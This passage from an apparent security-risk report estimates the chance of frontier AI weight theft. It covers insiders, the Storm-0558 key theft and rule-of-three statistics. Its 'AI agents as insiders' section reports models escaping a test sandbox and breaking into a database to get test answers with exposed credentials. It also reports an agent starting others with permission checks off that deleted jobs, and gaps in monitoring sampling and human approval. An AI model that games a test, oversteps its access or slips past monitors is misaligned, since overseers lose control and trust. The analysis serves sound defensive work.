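| OpenAI, July 2026 | Hacktron's account; OpenAI thanked the researchers | Employees' ChatGPT accounts | None reported; OpenAI says the repository holds none |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Anthropic's disclosure | Contractors obtained an API key | No, according to Anthropic |

In every case in the table, the people involved already had access or got in through third-party software or someone else's account. No case involved guessing a PIN or breaking a cipher, so a longer PIN on the HSM would not have changed any of the outcomes.

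### A signing key lost by an unknown route

In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens, which it used to read email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. This is the best-known recent theft of a key from a major technology company, though it was unrelated to AI.

Investigators never established how the group got the key, which Microsoft had created in 2016. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested the key had leaked through a file saved when a system crashed. In 2024 it said it hadn't found such a file containing the key. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded the same year that Microsoft didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

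This case shows a problem with summing risks over different routes. Microsoft's engineers could have estimated the risk of each route, such as guessing the key or bribing an employee, and still not have known after the theft which estimate was wrong. The extra term for unknown routes therefore can't safely be set to zero, even for a company with large security teams and access to its own logs.

The theft came to light because the thieves used the key on monitored systems, and the State Department noticed unusual activity in its email logs. A thief with a stolen data key and a copy of the encrypted weights would decrypt them on private machines. No later login would appear in the developer's logs, and the developer might never find out.

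### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent can also be an insider. Developers now give agents credentials, internal tools and permission to run code, so an agent can misuse legitimate access much as an employee can. It may do so because an attacker has tricked it, because its instructions were carelessly written, or because it pursues its task in ways nobody intended.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models without their usual safeguards had escaped from an isolated test environment. They broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, to get the answers to the test they were taking, and used exposed credentials along the way. The break-in did not target weights, but a credential left within a model's reach would work just as well on a key service.

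Milder forms of this behaviour also appear in ordinary work. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model very rarely used login credentials in ways the user hadn't intended. The August risk report describes a more serious case, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. People noticed only because of the deletion, since monitoring covered neither the employee's use nor the agents. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

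Monitoring often covers only a sample of what agents do. The August report gives a sampling rate of 0.2 percent for one type of internal traffic. If monitors sample each request independently at that rate, they have an 18 percent chance of sampling at least one of 100 requests in which an agent misuses a credential. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system earlier in the year found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

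Human approval is also less reliable than it sounds. Anthropic found that employees' checks on commands proposed by its coding agent were weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Anthropic thinks people stop being careful because nearly all the commands they review are harmless. Approving access to weights is a different task, but this is evidence from an AI company that approvers become less careful when most requests are routine.

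Agents also change insider risk because a developer with ten custodians might run thousands of agent sessions a day. If 10,000 sessions a day could each reach a sensitive credential, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it, the chance of at least one misuse in a year would be 97 percent. This calculation assumes the sessions are independent, but copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may work on all of them. According to Transformer, Anthropic uses Claude to help review code, and Claude also writes over 80 percent of that code. A reviewer with the same blind spots as the writer adds less protection than a different model or an attentive person.

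The safest approach is never to give an agent a credential that can release a weight-decryption key. This is hard because the ordinary programs that load a model need such a credential, and agents write and change those programs.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that nobody has ever stolen a frontier developer's weights. A simple formula called the rule of three gives the largest risk that is still compatible with such a record. If the chance of theft in each of n independent trials is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this falls to 5 percent:

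(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If each year that one company holds frontier weights counts as a trial, six companies over four years make 24 trials. The rule of three then gives a limit of 3/24, or 12.5 percent a year for each company, and the exact formula gives 11.7 percent. To support a limit of 0.1 percent, the same six companies would need a clean record for 500 years.

The actual record includes at least one irreversible leak of a leading model's weights, by RAND's count. With one known theft in 24 trials, the upper limit on the probability of theft per trial rises to about 18 percent.

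Thefts that never become public weaken the result further. If only a fraction d of thefts become public, a record with no known thefts limits only p × d. If d is one in five, the limit on p rises from 11.7 percent to 59 percent. If fewer than about one theft in nine becomes public, the record is compatible with every company losing its weights every year. Nobody knows d, though RAND's interviews suggest it is low for attacks by the most capable states.

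The incidents that became public came to light in ways a careful thief could avoid. Cathedral and Hacktron announced their own intrusions, somebody found a physical recorder, and an agent deleted other people's work. A developer can raise d by making theft easier to notice. For example, Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights that would trigger an alarm if anyone accessed them. The alarm is less useful against insiders, because an attacker who knows where the real weights are would have no reason to open the fake ones.

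The rule also applies to custodians. If ten custodians serve for ten years (100 person-years) without a known compromise, the upper limit on each custodian's chance of being compromised is 3 percent a year. Under a two-of-ten rule, the yearly chance of a corrupt pair could be as high as 3.5 percent, even with independent custodians and perfect detection. Outsiders can't do this calculation for a real company because they don't know how many custodians it has.

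The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant, and for frontier weights it probably doesn't. Models have become more valuable to steal, and attackers now have AI tools that they lacked in 2023. A year without incidents when few states cared about a company's weights is weak evidence of the risk in a year when several do. Counting only recent years makes the trials more comparable but makes n smaller. With one year of data from six companies, the exact upper limit is 39 percent.
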